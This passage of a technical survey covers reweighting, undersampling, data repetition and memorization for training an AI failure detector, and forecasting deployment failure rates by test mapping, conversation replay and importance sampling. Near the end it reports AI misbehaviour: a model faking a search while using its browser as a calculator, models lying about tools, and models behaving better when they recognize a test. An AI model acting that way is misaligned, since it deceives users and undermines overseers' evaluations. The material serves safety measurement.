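Without weights, the boundary would be at 0 in every row. With the largest penalty, the model flags nothing, because every failure lies below the boundary. With a penalty, the scale of the weights matters as well as their ratio. Weights of 1 and 999 have the same ratio as 0.002 and 1.998, but they make the average loss 500 times as large, which weakens the penalty's relative effect by the same factor. With a penalty coefficient of 0.001, switching to the larger weights would move the boundary from 1.96 to about 0.73.

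Vo found that L2 regularization restored the effect of weights only when the training classes were balanced. An enriched dataset with classes of equal size meets that condition, but the developer still has to find the right penalty by trial and error.

### Early stopping

Early stopping limits how far the parameters move by limiting the number of training steps. Xu and colleagues group it with strong regularization because both keep the network from reaching the maximum-margin solution. The effect of the importance weights fades gradually during training, so the choice of when to stop also sets the size of the correction. Byrd and Lipton call for a principled way to choose the stopping point, as they do for the regularization penalty.

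Zhao and Thrampoulidis explain how weights affect training before it converges. Their small model keeps only the last layer of a network and treats its inputs, the features of each example, as free parameters. They reason that a large enough network can produce whatever features lower the loss. They replace cross-entropy with squared error to make the equations solvable.

Their main case has two common classes and two rare ones, with R times as many examples in each common class as in each rare one. The labels break down into three independent distinctions, and the strength of each is a singular value of the label matrix. When gradient descent begins from a tiny starting point, the time it takes to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to that distinction's strength. These are the times for R = 10, in the model's own units. The weights are inversely proportional to the square root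 of class size.

| Distinction | Strength | Time, standard loss | Time, weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common class from the other | √R = 3.16 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Common classes from rare ones | √((R + 1)/2) = 2.35 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| One rare class from the other | 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

With the standard loss, the gap between learning the first and last distinctions is √R − 1 times the time needed to learn the first. That is 2.16 here, and it grows without limit as R rises. With weights, the gap is 0.13 and never exceeds √2 − 1, or 0.41, at any imbalance. Both versions end with the same outputs because both fit the labels exactly.

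Zhao and Thrampoulidis found the same pattern in a small experiment. They trained a three-layer convolutional network on four handwritten digits from MNIST, with 100 images of each common digit and 10 of each rare one. With the standard loss, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 and common from rare by step 150, but it separated the two rare digits only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it learned all four by about step 70, and accuracy on new images of the rare digits also rose much earlier. The timing depended on which digits were rare. When 0 and 1 were the rare ones, the weighted network classified them correctly from the start.

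The theory covers only training data and squared error. It also does not predict an order of learning for a detector that separates failures from everything else, because with two classes there is only one distinction to learn. It is more relevant to a detector that classifies failures by kind, where some kinds may have only a few examples.

### Why discarding cases works where weighting fails

Reweighting keeps every training example, so unlike discarding examples, it cannot change which ones lie nearest the boundary. In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) work out the consequences of discarding data using extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest and smallest values in a sample.

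With one input, the maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between the highest-scoring ordinary conversation and the lowest-scoring failure. Suppose the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centered at −4.75 for ordinary conversations and 4.75 for failures. With 1,000 of each, the highest ordinary conversation is typically near −1.66 and the lowest failure near 1.66, which puts the boundary at 0. With 999,000 ordinary conversations and the same 1,000 failures, the highest ordinary conversation is near 0, so the boundary moves to about 0.83.

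Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that discarding the excess data restores the symmetry for bell curves and similar distributions. It makes no difference for distributions that end abruptly, because the most extreme points in a large sample are then hardly any further out than those in a small one.

They count the shift as harm because they want a low error rate in both classes. The developer wants few errors in deployment, where the best boundary in this example is 6.91/(2 × 4.75), or 0.73. Training on the full data gave a boundary close to that, but training on the balanced data did not. An enriched dataset has already had ordinary conversations discarded, so this developer needs to add real ones back. Adding them can move the boundary of a converged network even when a weight of 999 can't. Discarding failures until the dataset matched deployment would leave only one failure for the 1,000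 ordinary conversations.

### Shortcuts and balanced groups

Discarding is more useful when the dataset contains a misleading shortcut. In the Waterbirds photographs, a network that relies on the background has to memorize only the few birds with an unusual background for their type, while a network that relies on the bird has to memorize every bird that is hard to recognize. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, argue that training favors the solution with less to memorize. In their linear model, memorizing an example requires larger parameters, and the maximum-margin classifier fits the data with the smallest parameters. Discarding most of the birds on their usual background makes training less likely to favor the shortcut because it leaves fewer hard-to-recognize birds to memorize, whereas weighting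 leaves that number unchanged.

They tested this on the hair-color task from CelebA, where blond men are the rarest group. With weighted training, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of its worst group, and networks large enough to fit every label misclassified more than 60%. A large network trained on equal numbers from each group misclassified 15.1%. Its average error was 11.1%, about the same as the small weighted network's 11.3%. The balanced set contained 3.4% of the training images.

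A dataset of failures can have the same flaw even if its classes are balanced. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 failures come from a test environment that puts a notice at the top of each conversation, but only 100 of the 1,000 ordinary conversations do. A detector could learn to look for the notice. Cutting each of the four combinations of class and notice to 100 conversations would remove this shortcut and leave 400 of the 2,000 conversations.

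Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared the options on CelebA, Waterbirds, CivilComments and MultiNLI. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, tried 50 combinations of settings for each method, and applied weights by drawing some examples more often. The second column of figures shows how much accuracy fell when they allowed only weak regularization and no early stopping.

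| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Loss with weak regularization, points | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 73.5% | 9.4 | 39 |
| Weighting by class | 76.2% | 6.5 | 39 |
| Discarding by class | 69.6% | 8.5 | 19 |
| Weighting by group | 78.4% | 12 | 33 |
| Discarding by group | 78.8% | 1.5 | 5 |

Weighting by group was about as good as discarding by group, but only with strong regularization or early stopping. Discarding by class did worse than no balancing, possibly because random deletion removed much of the smallest groups. All the methods used a validation set with group labels to choose their settings. Without those labels, accuracy fell by 10.4 points for discarding by group and 17.2 for weighting by group.

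*A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) counts undersampling among the methods that are typically ineffective on separable data. The results on balanced groups contradict that as a general rule, although the poor results from discarding data to balance only the classes give it some support. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) favors weighting for small models, because it uses all the data, and discarding data for large ones. Undersampling can also be combined with oversampling, which improved the performance of linear classifiers in *Restoring balance* (Loffredo, Pastore and colleagues, 2024).

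### Separating the features from the classifier

Discarding data to fix the boundary also leaves the rest of the network with fewer examples to learn from. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, therefore split training into two stages. They first trained a whole network on the data as given, then froze all but the last layer and retrained that layer with every class equally likely to be sampled. Their main test used a version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes, each with 5 to 1,280 training images. The table gives accuracy on balanced test data for classes with many training images (over 100), a medium number (20 to 100) and few (under 20).

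| Training | Many | Medium | Few | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, data as given | 65.9% | 37.5% | 7.7% | 44.4% |
| Whole network, balanced sampling | 61.8% | 40.1% | 15.5% | 45.1% |
| Data as given, then whole network on balanced sampling | 55.4% | 45.3% | 24.5% | 46.3% |
| Data as given, then last layer only on balanced sampling | 61.5% | 46.2% | 27.0% | 49.5% |

Kang and colleagues found that the features learned from imbalanced data were the best of those they tried, so the imbalance had mainly harmed the last layer. They also corrected that layer without retraining it. Common classes had larger parameters, and dividing each class's parameters by a power of their overall size gave an accuracy of 49.4%.

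Obuchi and Tanaka (2024), in *When resampling/reweighting improves feature learning in imbalanced classification?*, found a simplified setting in which training without rebalancing gives the best features whatever the loss. The result depends on symmetry in the loss and the data, and their mathematical method is not rigorous, so it supports Kang and colleagues' finding but doesn't show how widely that finding holds. It suggests that developers should learn the features without weights and correct for prevalence in the last layer.

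### Weights in the last layer

A last layer has far fewer parameters than a whole network, so it often can't fit every label, and when it can't, weights matter again. By the formula of Stromberg and colleagues given earlier, the right weight depends on δ, the number of inputs to the layer per training example. With 20% rare cases, the weight that equalizes the two error rates rises from 7 at δ = 0.2 to 13 at δ = 0.3 and 121 at δ = 0.39. No weight equalizes them once δ reaches 0.4. At δ = 0.4, the number of inputs equals the number of examples that would remain if the developer discarded common cases until the classes were the same size.

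Solving their equations for bell-shaped clusters with centers four standard deviations apart, again with 20% rare cases and δ = 0.2, gives these error rates:

| Training of the last layer | Error on rare cases | Error on common cases |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Weight of 4 | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Weight of 7 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Discarding common cases | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Discarding examples does badly here because it leaves fewer examples for the same number of inputs. Raising the weight from 4 to 7 equalizes the error rates mainly by increasing errors on the common class, so the larger weight is worthwhile only if equal error rates are the goal.

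Stromberg and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet-34, an image classifier, and retrained its last layer on small samples. Most of the layer's inputs carried little information, so they counted only the dimensions that captured 99% of the variance. There were three for a CelebA task on straight hair and two for trucks and airplanes from CIFAR-10.

On CelebA, 21% of the images showed straight hair. With 20 training images, the formula gives a weight of about 5.3, compared with the classical ratio of 3.8. The larger weight gave a much lower error in the worse class, although it was not exactly the best. With 1,000 images, the two weights are nearly the same, and neither was the best. On CIFAR-10, where 9% of the images were airplanes, the formula predicted the best weight well. It gives about 21 for 20 images and 11 for 90, compared with a classical ratio of 10. A sample of 20 contained only one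 or two airplanes, so those results were noisy. For 20 images of deer and horses with nine effective dimensions, the formula has no solution, and the error rates indeed never became equal at any weight up to 60.

The developer's balanced dataset has a class ratio of 1, so the formula gives a weight of 1. That weight equalizes the error rates, but the developer wants far fewer errors on ordinary conversations. The number of inputs is still a useful guide to whether weights can work. On 2,000 conversations, a last layer with 512 inputs has δ = 0.26, which is low enough. With 4,096 inputs, δ is about 2, and the layer can probably fit every label unless most of its inputs are redundant.

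### Choosing a remedy for a failure detector

None of these experiments measured calibration, so the last column of this table follows from how each method works:

| Remedy | Data needed | Settings to tune | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 regularization with weights | All the training data, plus held-out cases | Penalty and scale of the weights | Corrects part of the offset, by an unknown amount |
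| Early stopping with weights | All the training data, plus held-out cases | Number of steps | The same, though usually with less overconfidence |
| Discarding by class | Enough cases after the cut | Few | Leaves a known offset |
| Discarding by group | Group labels and enough cases in the smallest group | Few | No single offset, because the mix within each class changes |
| Last-layer retraining with weights | More cases than inputs, preferably ones the network has not seen | The weight, and any penalty | Close to correct with cross-entropy and ordinary importance weights, if the layer is well specified |

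With the first two remedies, the right amount to subtract afterwards is more than zero but less than the full 6.91, and the developer has to fit it on held-out cases. It is simpler to leave the weights out of the main training, stop when the loss on held-out cases from the enriched dataset stops improving, and make the whole correction at the end.

Platt scaling on a weighted calibration set does this, and amounts to retraining a last layer with a single input, the network's log-odds. With 200 held-out conversations, δ is only 0.005, so the weights of 1 and 999 should work almost as they do in ordinary logistic regression. Retraining the full last layer can also change the ranking of conversations, which Platt scaling normally can't, but it needs many more held-out cases. If the detector relies on a shortcut such as the notice, rescaling its scores won't help, so the developer should balance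 the groups before training.

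## Repeating rare examples and memorization, from 2021

Discarding cases to balance the groups can leave very little data. The alternative is to repeat the rare examples until they are as common as the rest. Repeating an example 99 times has the same average effect on training as multiplying its loss by 99, but the two behave differently step by step, although developers often treat them as equivalent. Many repeats can also lead a large model to memorize the examples.

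### Copies and weights in minibatch training

Suppose a training set has 100 failures and 9,900 ordinary conversations, and the developer wants both classes to count equally. One way is to multiply the loss of each failure by 50 and that of each ordinary conversation by 0.505, a ratio of 99. The other is to draw half of all training examples from the failures. If g_F and g_N are the average gradients of the two classes, the average step is the same:

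weighting: 0.01 × 50 × g_F + 0.99 × 0.505 × g_N = 0.5 g_F + 0.5 g_N

repeating: 0.5 × g_F + 0.5 × g_N

But networks train on small random batches. With weighting, about 72% of 32-conversation batches contain no failure. Another 23% contain exactly one, which then counts about three times as much as the other 31 conversations combined. With repetition, a batch of the same size contains about 16 failures.

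Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, worked out the difference in variance. Let q be a class's share of the data and p the share the developer wants it to have. If gradients are about equally large in both classes, weighting multiplies the average squared gradient by the sum of p²/q over the classes, compared with repetition. Here that is

0.5²/0.01 + 0.5²/0.99 = 25.3

The sum is never below 1, so weighting is never the less noisy method under this assumption. The assumption may not hold once a model has memorized the failures, because their gradients are then tiny. If the squared gradients of ordinary conversations are more than 99 times as large as those of the failures, weighting is the less noisy method.

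Weighting adds much less noise when it corrects the balanced dataset of 2,000 conversations towards deployment. With p = 0.001 for failures and q = 0.5, the sum is only 1.996, which matches the effective sample size of about 1,002. Weighting is the better choice here because repetition would show the model each ordinary conversation 999 times as often as each failure, so failures would rarely appear in training.

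The methods also differ in step size. Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 0, and the loss on some failure is half the squared distance from 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, each copy closes a tenth of the remaining distance, so 99 copies in a row move the parameter almost exactly to 1. A single step with a weight of 99 moves it past the target to 9.9. A lower learning rate prevents this overshoot but slows learning from everything else. Many developers also cap the size of each gradient, which can cancel much of a large weight's effect.

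The spacing of the copies also matters. If the developer spreads them through training, the other examples in between can weaken the model's memorization of the repeated one.

### Sampling heavily at first

Li and colleagues tested both methods on translation, where some languages have far less data than others. They set each language's share of training in proportion to its number of examples raised to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature. A temperature of 1 keeps the natural proportions, and a very high one gives every language a nearly equal share. One test combined 56 million English-Czech sentence pairs with 600,000 English-Romanian ones. Raising τ from 1 to 5 increases the Romanian share from 1.1% to about 29%.

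The gradient's size varied more between batches with weights (variance 2.25) than with repeated sampling (0.62). Repeated sampling also reduced the loss on held-out Romanian text faster, especially at high temperatures. But when French replaced Czech, temperatures of 3 and 5 made the model overfit Romanian before it had finished learning French. With enough training, both methods reached about the same held-out loss.

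Li and colleagues therefore proposed Cooldown, which uses a temperature of 5 for the first half of training and 1 for the second. They compared it with fixed temperatures and with Unimax, an earlier method that stops sampling a language after a set number of passes. The table gives the held-out loss of language models trained on four languages and the size of each language's data in billions of tokens.

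| Sampling | English (2,733) | Italian (162) | Chinese (39) | Swahili (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 2.67 | 3.10 | 4.23 | 4.09 |
| Temperature of 5 | 2.91 | 3.01 | 3.14 | 3.12 |
| Nearly equal shares | 3.02 | 2.88 | 2.76 | 3.01 |
| Unimax | 2.98 | 2.91 | 2.85 | 3.06 |
| Cooldown | 2.75 | 2.63 | 2.56 | 2.94 |

Cooldown had the lowest loss of these methods on the three smaller languages and did little harm to performance on English. Li and colleagues caution that an imbalance between languages is only distantly related to an imbalance between labels. A developer could try the same schedule on a failure detector but would have to fit the offset on held-out cases, because the second phase may not fully undo the effect of the first.

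### Repeated text in pretraining

Research on repeated text in language models began by studying accidental copies. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Katherine Lee and colleagues removed repeated passages from training text. According to *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicates from models' inputs, this reduced verbatim memorization about tenfold. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that memorization rises with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 adds about as much as going from 1 to 10. *FictionalQA* (2025) summarizes later work showing that larger models memorize more and need fewer repeats to do so.

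Repetition also affects the rest of what a model learns. In 2022, Danny Hernandez and colleagues repeated a small part of the training data and found that loss on new text was highest at an intermediate number of repeats. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues repeated the whole corpus in 2023 and found that up to about four passes were nearly as useful as fresh text, but the benefit of further passes fell quickly.

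Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) updated the first of these experiments in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters. Repeated documents always supplied 10% of the training tokens, and the other 90% appeared once. They varied only the number of repeats, so more repeats meant a smaller pool of repeated documents.

The smallest model did worst with about 1,400 repeats of 50,000 tokens, and the largest with about 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens. At its worst point, the largest model performed only as well as one trained on fresh text with two-thirds of the computation. The damage peaks at intermediate pool sizes, where the pool is large enough to use up capacity and is repeated often enough to be memorized. A few passes over a larger pool are almost like fresh data, and a tiny pool takes little capacity to memorize.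 Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the peak in a linear regression that lacked some of the relevant features, so the peak does not depend on the details of language models.

The most harmful number of repeats was roughly inversely proportional to model size. The researchers' formula gives about eight repeats for a model with 7 billion parameters, but such a model is 20 times larger than any they trained, and they warn that the formula must fail for very large models.

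The harm from repeating data also depends on the type of model. Many recent language models are mixtures of experts, which use only a few of their many subnetworks for each token. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, found that small ordinary models could repeat their data about eight times with little harm, while mixtures of experts began to get worse at four. Overfitting depended on the total number of parameters, including those not used for a given token. Strong dropout reduced the harm, but no method they tried fully matched training on fresh data.

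### Sudden overfitting and n-gram tables

In *Forking*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied a more abrupt failure that appeared while AI agents were searching for better ways to train a small language model. The agents had added a table that stores a learned vector for each recent pair or triple of tokens. Training and validation loss fell together during the first pass through the data. When the second pass began, a gap opened between them, and it widened in a step at each later pass. Without the table, the gap stayed small.

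Rare contexts accounted for much of the gap. If a context appears in training with only one continuation, each pass makes that continuation more probable and all others less probable, including correct ones missing from the training data. To test this, Yu and colleagues stopped training on the continuations of a random 2% of three-token contexts after the first pass. The gap for those contexts grew by 0.007 during the second pass instead of 1.018, while the gap for a comparison group grew as before.

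Yu and colleagues also took a model with a gap of 0.21 and trained it for five epochs on small collections of text. The gap grew to 2.46 after training on more text of the original kind, 0.92 on code and 0.68 on mathematics. A gap of 2.46 means the probability the model gave the correct next token was about 12 times lower in validation text than in training text, on a geometric average. Freezing the table reduced the three gaps to between 0.16 and 0.34. They did not measure whether the models became worse at any task.

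### Cases where repetition did no harm or helped

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine*, found almost no memorization from a few repeats. They studied Pythia, an open language model trained on the Pile, a collection of 22 datasets. The Pile's creators had repeated the better datasets up to three times and held out some documents at random, so the training and held-out documents could be compared fairly. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, Wei and colleagues averaged the loss over the 20% of tokens in each document that were hardest to predict. For Wikipedia, which the model was trained on three times, the average was 5.38 for training documents and 5.40 for held-out ones. The difference was clearly distinguishable from zero in only 3 of the 22 datasets, and chance alone would produce about one such result. Since they compared up to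 three passes with none, even including a document in the training data usually had little effect on its loss.

Repetition can also improve a fine-tuned model if the developer chooses the right examples. Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, briefly trained a very small model on 262,000 mathematics problems and solutions, and marked the 38% that it was slowest to learn. They then fine-tuned four larger models for three epochs, with extra copies of these hard examples. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose by 1.2 to 3.2 percentage points. The choice of examples mattered, as the averages for two of the models show:

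| Extra copies | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 28.2% |
| Random examples | 54.2% | 28.3% |
| Easy examples | 53.0% | 26.6% |
| Hard examples | 55.7% | 30.0% |

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) report the largest benefits of repetition. They fine-tuned models on long worked solutions and kept the number of training steps constant. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 12 to 26 points higher on mathematics and science benchmarks after 128 epochs on 400 solutions than after one epoch on 51,200. Its answers improved even though its loss on held-out solutions rose substantially. Part of the improvement came from learning to finish within the length limit, which it did in 89% of attempts after 32 epochs but only 24% after one. A smaller model's accuracy peaked at 29.1% after 8 epochs and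 fell to 12.4% after 128.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Repeated data | Passes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Parts of a large pretraining corpus | Up to 3 | Little memorization |
| Chudnovsky and colleagues | 10% of pretraining tokens | 155 for the largest model | As harmful as losing a third of the computation |
| Yu and colleagues | Small corpora after pretraining | 5 | Large gaps between training and validation loss |
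| Gangavarapu and colleagues | Hard mathematics examples in fine-tuning | 3 epochs, plus copies | Accuracy up 1.2 to 3.2 points |
| Kopiczko and colleagues | 400 worked solutions in fine-tuning | 128 | Accuracy up 12 to 26 points |

The number of passes explains much of the contrast between the first two rows. The surrounding data probably matter too, because in pretraining the model sees much other text between two copies of a document, while in fine-tuning it may see only the small collection. Jha and colleagues found that repeating academic papers did less harm when fresh web text made up more of the training data. Fresh web text did not reduce the harm from repeating code, which is less similar to web text than academic papers are.

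The studies also measured different things. Held-out loss can rise while accuracy improves, as it did in Soudry and colleagues' long training run. The benchmarks in the last two rows count only correct final answers, and Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition may mainly bring out abilities the model already had. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), which studies models that generate text differently, also reports that task performance usually starts to fall much later than validation loss starts to rise.

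Fine-tuning a large model on a few hundred failures means many passes over a small dataset with little fresh text in between. A detector's probabilities also have to be accurate, because any overconfidence remains in deployment after the offset is applied. The evidence on held-out loss is therefore more relevant to a detector than the gains in mathematics, though none of these studies trained a detector.

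### How duplicates hide memorized failures

A detector that has memorized its training failures can recognize them almost perfectly and still miss new ones. Suppose a developer has 300 failures, with five nearly identical ones from each of 60 sources, such as incidents or prompt templates. The developer copies each failure ten times and then sets aside a fifth of the data for testing. The detector catches 99% of failures that have a near copy in its training data, but only 60% of others.

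| What the developer assigns to training or test | Test failures with a near copy in training | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Individual copies, at random | Practically all | 99% |
| Distinct failures, at random, before copying | 99.8% | 99% |
| Whole sources | None | 60% |

Splitting the data before copying is not enough here, because at least one of a test failure's four near twins is almost always in the training set. If deployment brings failures from new sources, only the last row gives the right sensitivity. Any failure rate corrected with an inflated sensitivity will also be too low.

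An assistant fine-tuned to avoid its known failures can mislead its developer in the same way. It may answer all 300 repeated prompts safely and still give dangerous advice when a user describes the same problem differently.

Splitting by source leaves only 12 sources in the test set. If the detector nearly always gives the same result for all failures from one source, the standard error of the sensitivity is about 14 percentage points. The developer can reduce it to about 6 points by training five detectors, each on all but a different fifth of the sources, and testing each on the fifth it has not seen.

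The same five detectors can also be used to measure memorization. *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Vitaly Feldman's definition of memorization as the probability that a model gets an example right when it is in the training data, minus that probability when it is not. For whole sources, the difference here is 99% − 60%, or 39 points. Some memorization can be useful, because remembering an unusual example can help a model with similar rare cases. The developer should therefore judge the detector by its sensitivity on unseen sources, not by how much it has memorized.

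Sources are not always recorded, and two sources can contain the same text, so the developer should also search for near copies. A search for exact matches would miss these, and *Merlin* cites a 2024 study in which near copies contributed about 0.8 times as much to memorization as exact ones. A common test compares the sets of five-word sequences in two conversations. Changing one word in the middle of a 200-word conversation leaves an overlap of 95%, which is easy to detect. A full paraphrase may share almost no sequences with the original, so the developer also needs a test that compares meaning, such as the distance between the vectors a language model produces for the two texts.

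The ordinary conversations need the same check, because memorized ones make the false positive rate look too low. But if ten users really had the same conversation, deleting nine copies from a random sample would bias the estimated rates. The developer can instead keep one copy and give it a weight of 10.

### Limiting repeats and adding variety

A cap on repeats should count every time the model sees an example, so ten copies over three epochs count as 30 passes. The pretraining studies suggest that four passes are usually safe, but fine-tuning differs enough that the developer should treat four as a starting point. A rise in the loss on failures from unseen sources is a more direct sign that training should stop.

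Small random changes to the text can also reduce overfitting when data is repeated. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) reports a test on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. A 134-million-parameter model reached its lowest validation loss, 4.97, after about five epochs, but the loss rose to 7.80 by epoch 32. With some tokens replaced by random ones during training, the lowest loss was 4.84 and the final loss was 6.42. The test used one random seed.

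New failures from new sources are better than copies, because they show the model kinds of failure that copies can't. When new failures are too expensive to collect, a language model can write variations of the existing ones. Gangavarapu and colleagues tried this with their hard mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Llama3.2-1B scored 22.7% with ordinary fine-tuning, 23.3% with added variations, 25.6% with added copies and 27.0% with both. About half of the variations turned out to be easy, which may be why they helped less than copies.

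Variations of a failure should be in the same split as the original, or they will leak into the test set just as copies do. Like SMOTE's synthetic cases, they also change the mix of failures within the class, so the developer should recalibrate the detector on real conversations.

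## Estimating a language model's failure rate from tests built to provoke failure, from 2024

Developers often test a new assistant on prompts selected to make models fail. Like hand-written failures, these prompts usually have no known sampling fraction, so the developer can't recover the deployment failure rate by reweighting the test results. Researchers have tried two other ways to estimate it. One is to convert the new model's test score into a deployment rate, using earlier models for which the developer knows both figures. The other is to make the model itself fail more often, then weight each failure by how likely the original model was to produce it.

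### Mapping test scores to production rates

OpenAI keeps sets of Challenging Prompts, real prompts that caused earlier models to misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether scores on these prompts predict how often a new model will misbehave in ChatGPT. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) and tracked 20 categories of failure. Nine of the categories, all types of disallowed content, had Challenging Prompts. A language model graded every response, so all the rates include its errors.

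For each of the nine categories, they fitted a line to the three earlier models:

log(production rate) = a + b × log(test failure rate)

They then used the line to turn GPT-5.4's test score into a forecast. A slope b of 1 would mean that the production rate doubles whenever the test rate doubles. But three points are very few for fitting a line, and for sexual content they give a slope of about −1:

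| Model | Failures on the test | Failures per 100,000 replies in production |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.6% | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.9% | 88.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.7% | 110.2 (forecast 53.9) |

Among the earlier models, those that did worse on the test produced such content less often in production. GPT-5.4 did worst on the test, so the line's forecast was only about half the actual rate.

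A test score and a production rate can move in opposite directions because the test covers only some of the ways to fail. Suppose 10% of the 1,000 failures in the running example come from prompts like those in the test. A new version fails half as often on these prompts and 20% more often on everything else. Its test score halves, but its failures per million conversations rise from 1,000 to 50 + 1,080 = 1,130. The mapping works only if each new version changes tested and untested failures in a consistent way.

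### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues compared the mapping with a method they call deployment simulation, which needs no provoking prompts. They took a uniform random sample of recent conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. The forecast is the unweighted failure rate among these replies.

Across the three releases after GPT-5, production rates in the nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the six errors with Challenging Prompts involved extremism, where every model had scored zero on the test, so the scores could not indicate a direction. Excluding extremism, replay was correct in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10.

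The forecasts of GPT-5.4's actual rates, per 100,000 replies, were:

| Category | Production rate | Replay | Challenging Prompts | GPT-5.2's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
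| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |

Challenging Prompts gave the better forecast in the first three rows, and replay did in the other six. In five of the nine rows, the previous model's rate was closer to the true rate than the Challenging Prompts forecast was, so a developer who ignored the test and assumed the rate hadn't changed would have forecast about as well.

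The statistical evidence that replay forecasts better than Challenging Prompts is modest. Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses before the release, then improved the simulation before they looked at the outcomes. Replay initially did better in eight of the nine categories (p = 0.006). They later found an error in their Challenging Prompts forecasts. Correcting it improved those forecasts and left replay ahead in six categories (p = 0.047). Because they had already seen the outcomes when they found the error, they do not call the final result confirmatory.

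Replay also did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would stay the same. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score, based on how likely each forecast made the observed counts, was slightly worse. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was closer in 8. This comparison favors replay because a forecast of no change is always wrong by at least that factor in these categories.

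The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. When they had GPT-5.4 reply to both its own conversations and GPT-5.2's in the same simulated environment, the rates never differed by more than a factor of about 2.5. Uniform sampling gives a representative mix of conversations, but it can't correct for tools that work differently in the simulation. Most errors were much smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median error across the releases was a factor of 1.5.

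A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in deployment. Weights can't correct this bias, but replay reduces it. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test, it labeled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of those from each group of traditional evaluations. Tests made of real prompts, such as Challenging Prompts, should also be harder to recognize than traditional evaluations.

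### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would fail less often, compared with 50% for guessing.

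*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion post, covers five models and 19 categories. In 95% of cases, the forecast was within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from very rare ones, but not to tell whether a new model fails twice as often as the last. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agentic work, such as lying about tools, than for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools, so it has few conversations in which these failures could occur.

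### Weighting each output by its probability

Language models sample each token at random, so the same prompt can produce many safe replies before a failure. Replay can't measure failures much rarer than one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI. A developer can find such failures sooner by sampling from an amplified model, a version of the deployed model altered to fail more often.

Let p(y) be the probability that the deployed model produces output y, and q(y) the probability that the amplified model does. The developer draws n outputs from the amplified model and calculates

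estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ p(y) / q(y)

where the sum runs over the outputs that are failures. The ratio is an importance weight, and it cancels the amplification just as weights of 1 and 999 cancel enrichment. It requires no estimate of the prevalence, because a language model supplies the probability of every token that it could write. Multiplying the token probabilities gives p(y) and q(y).

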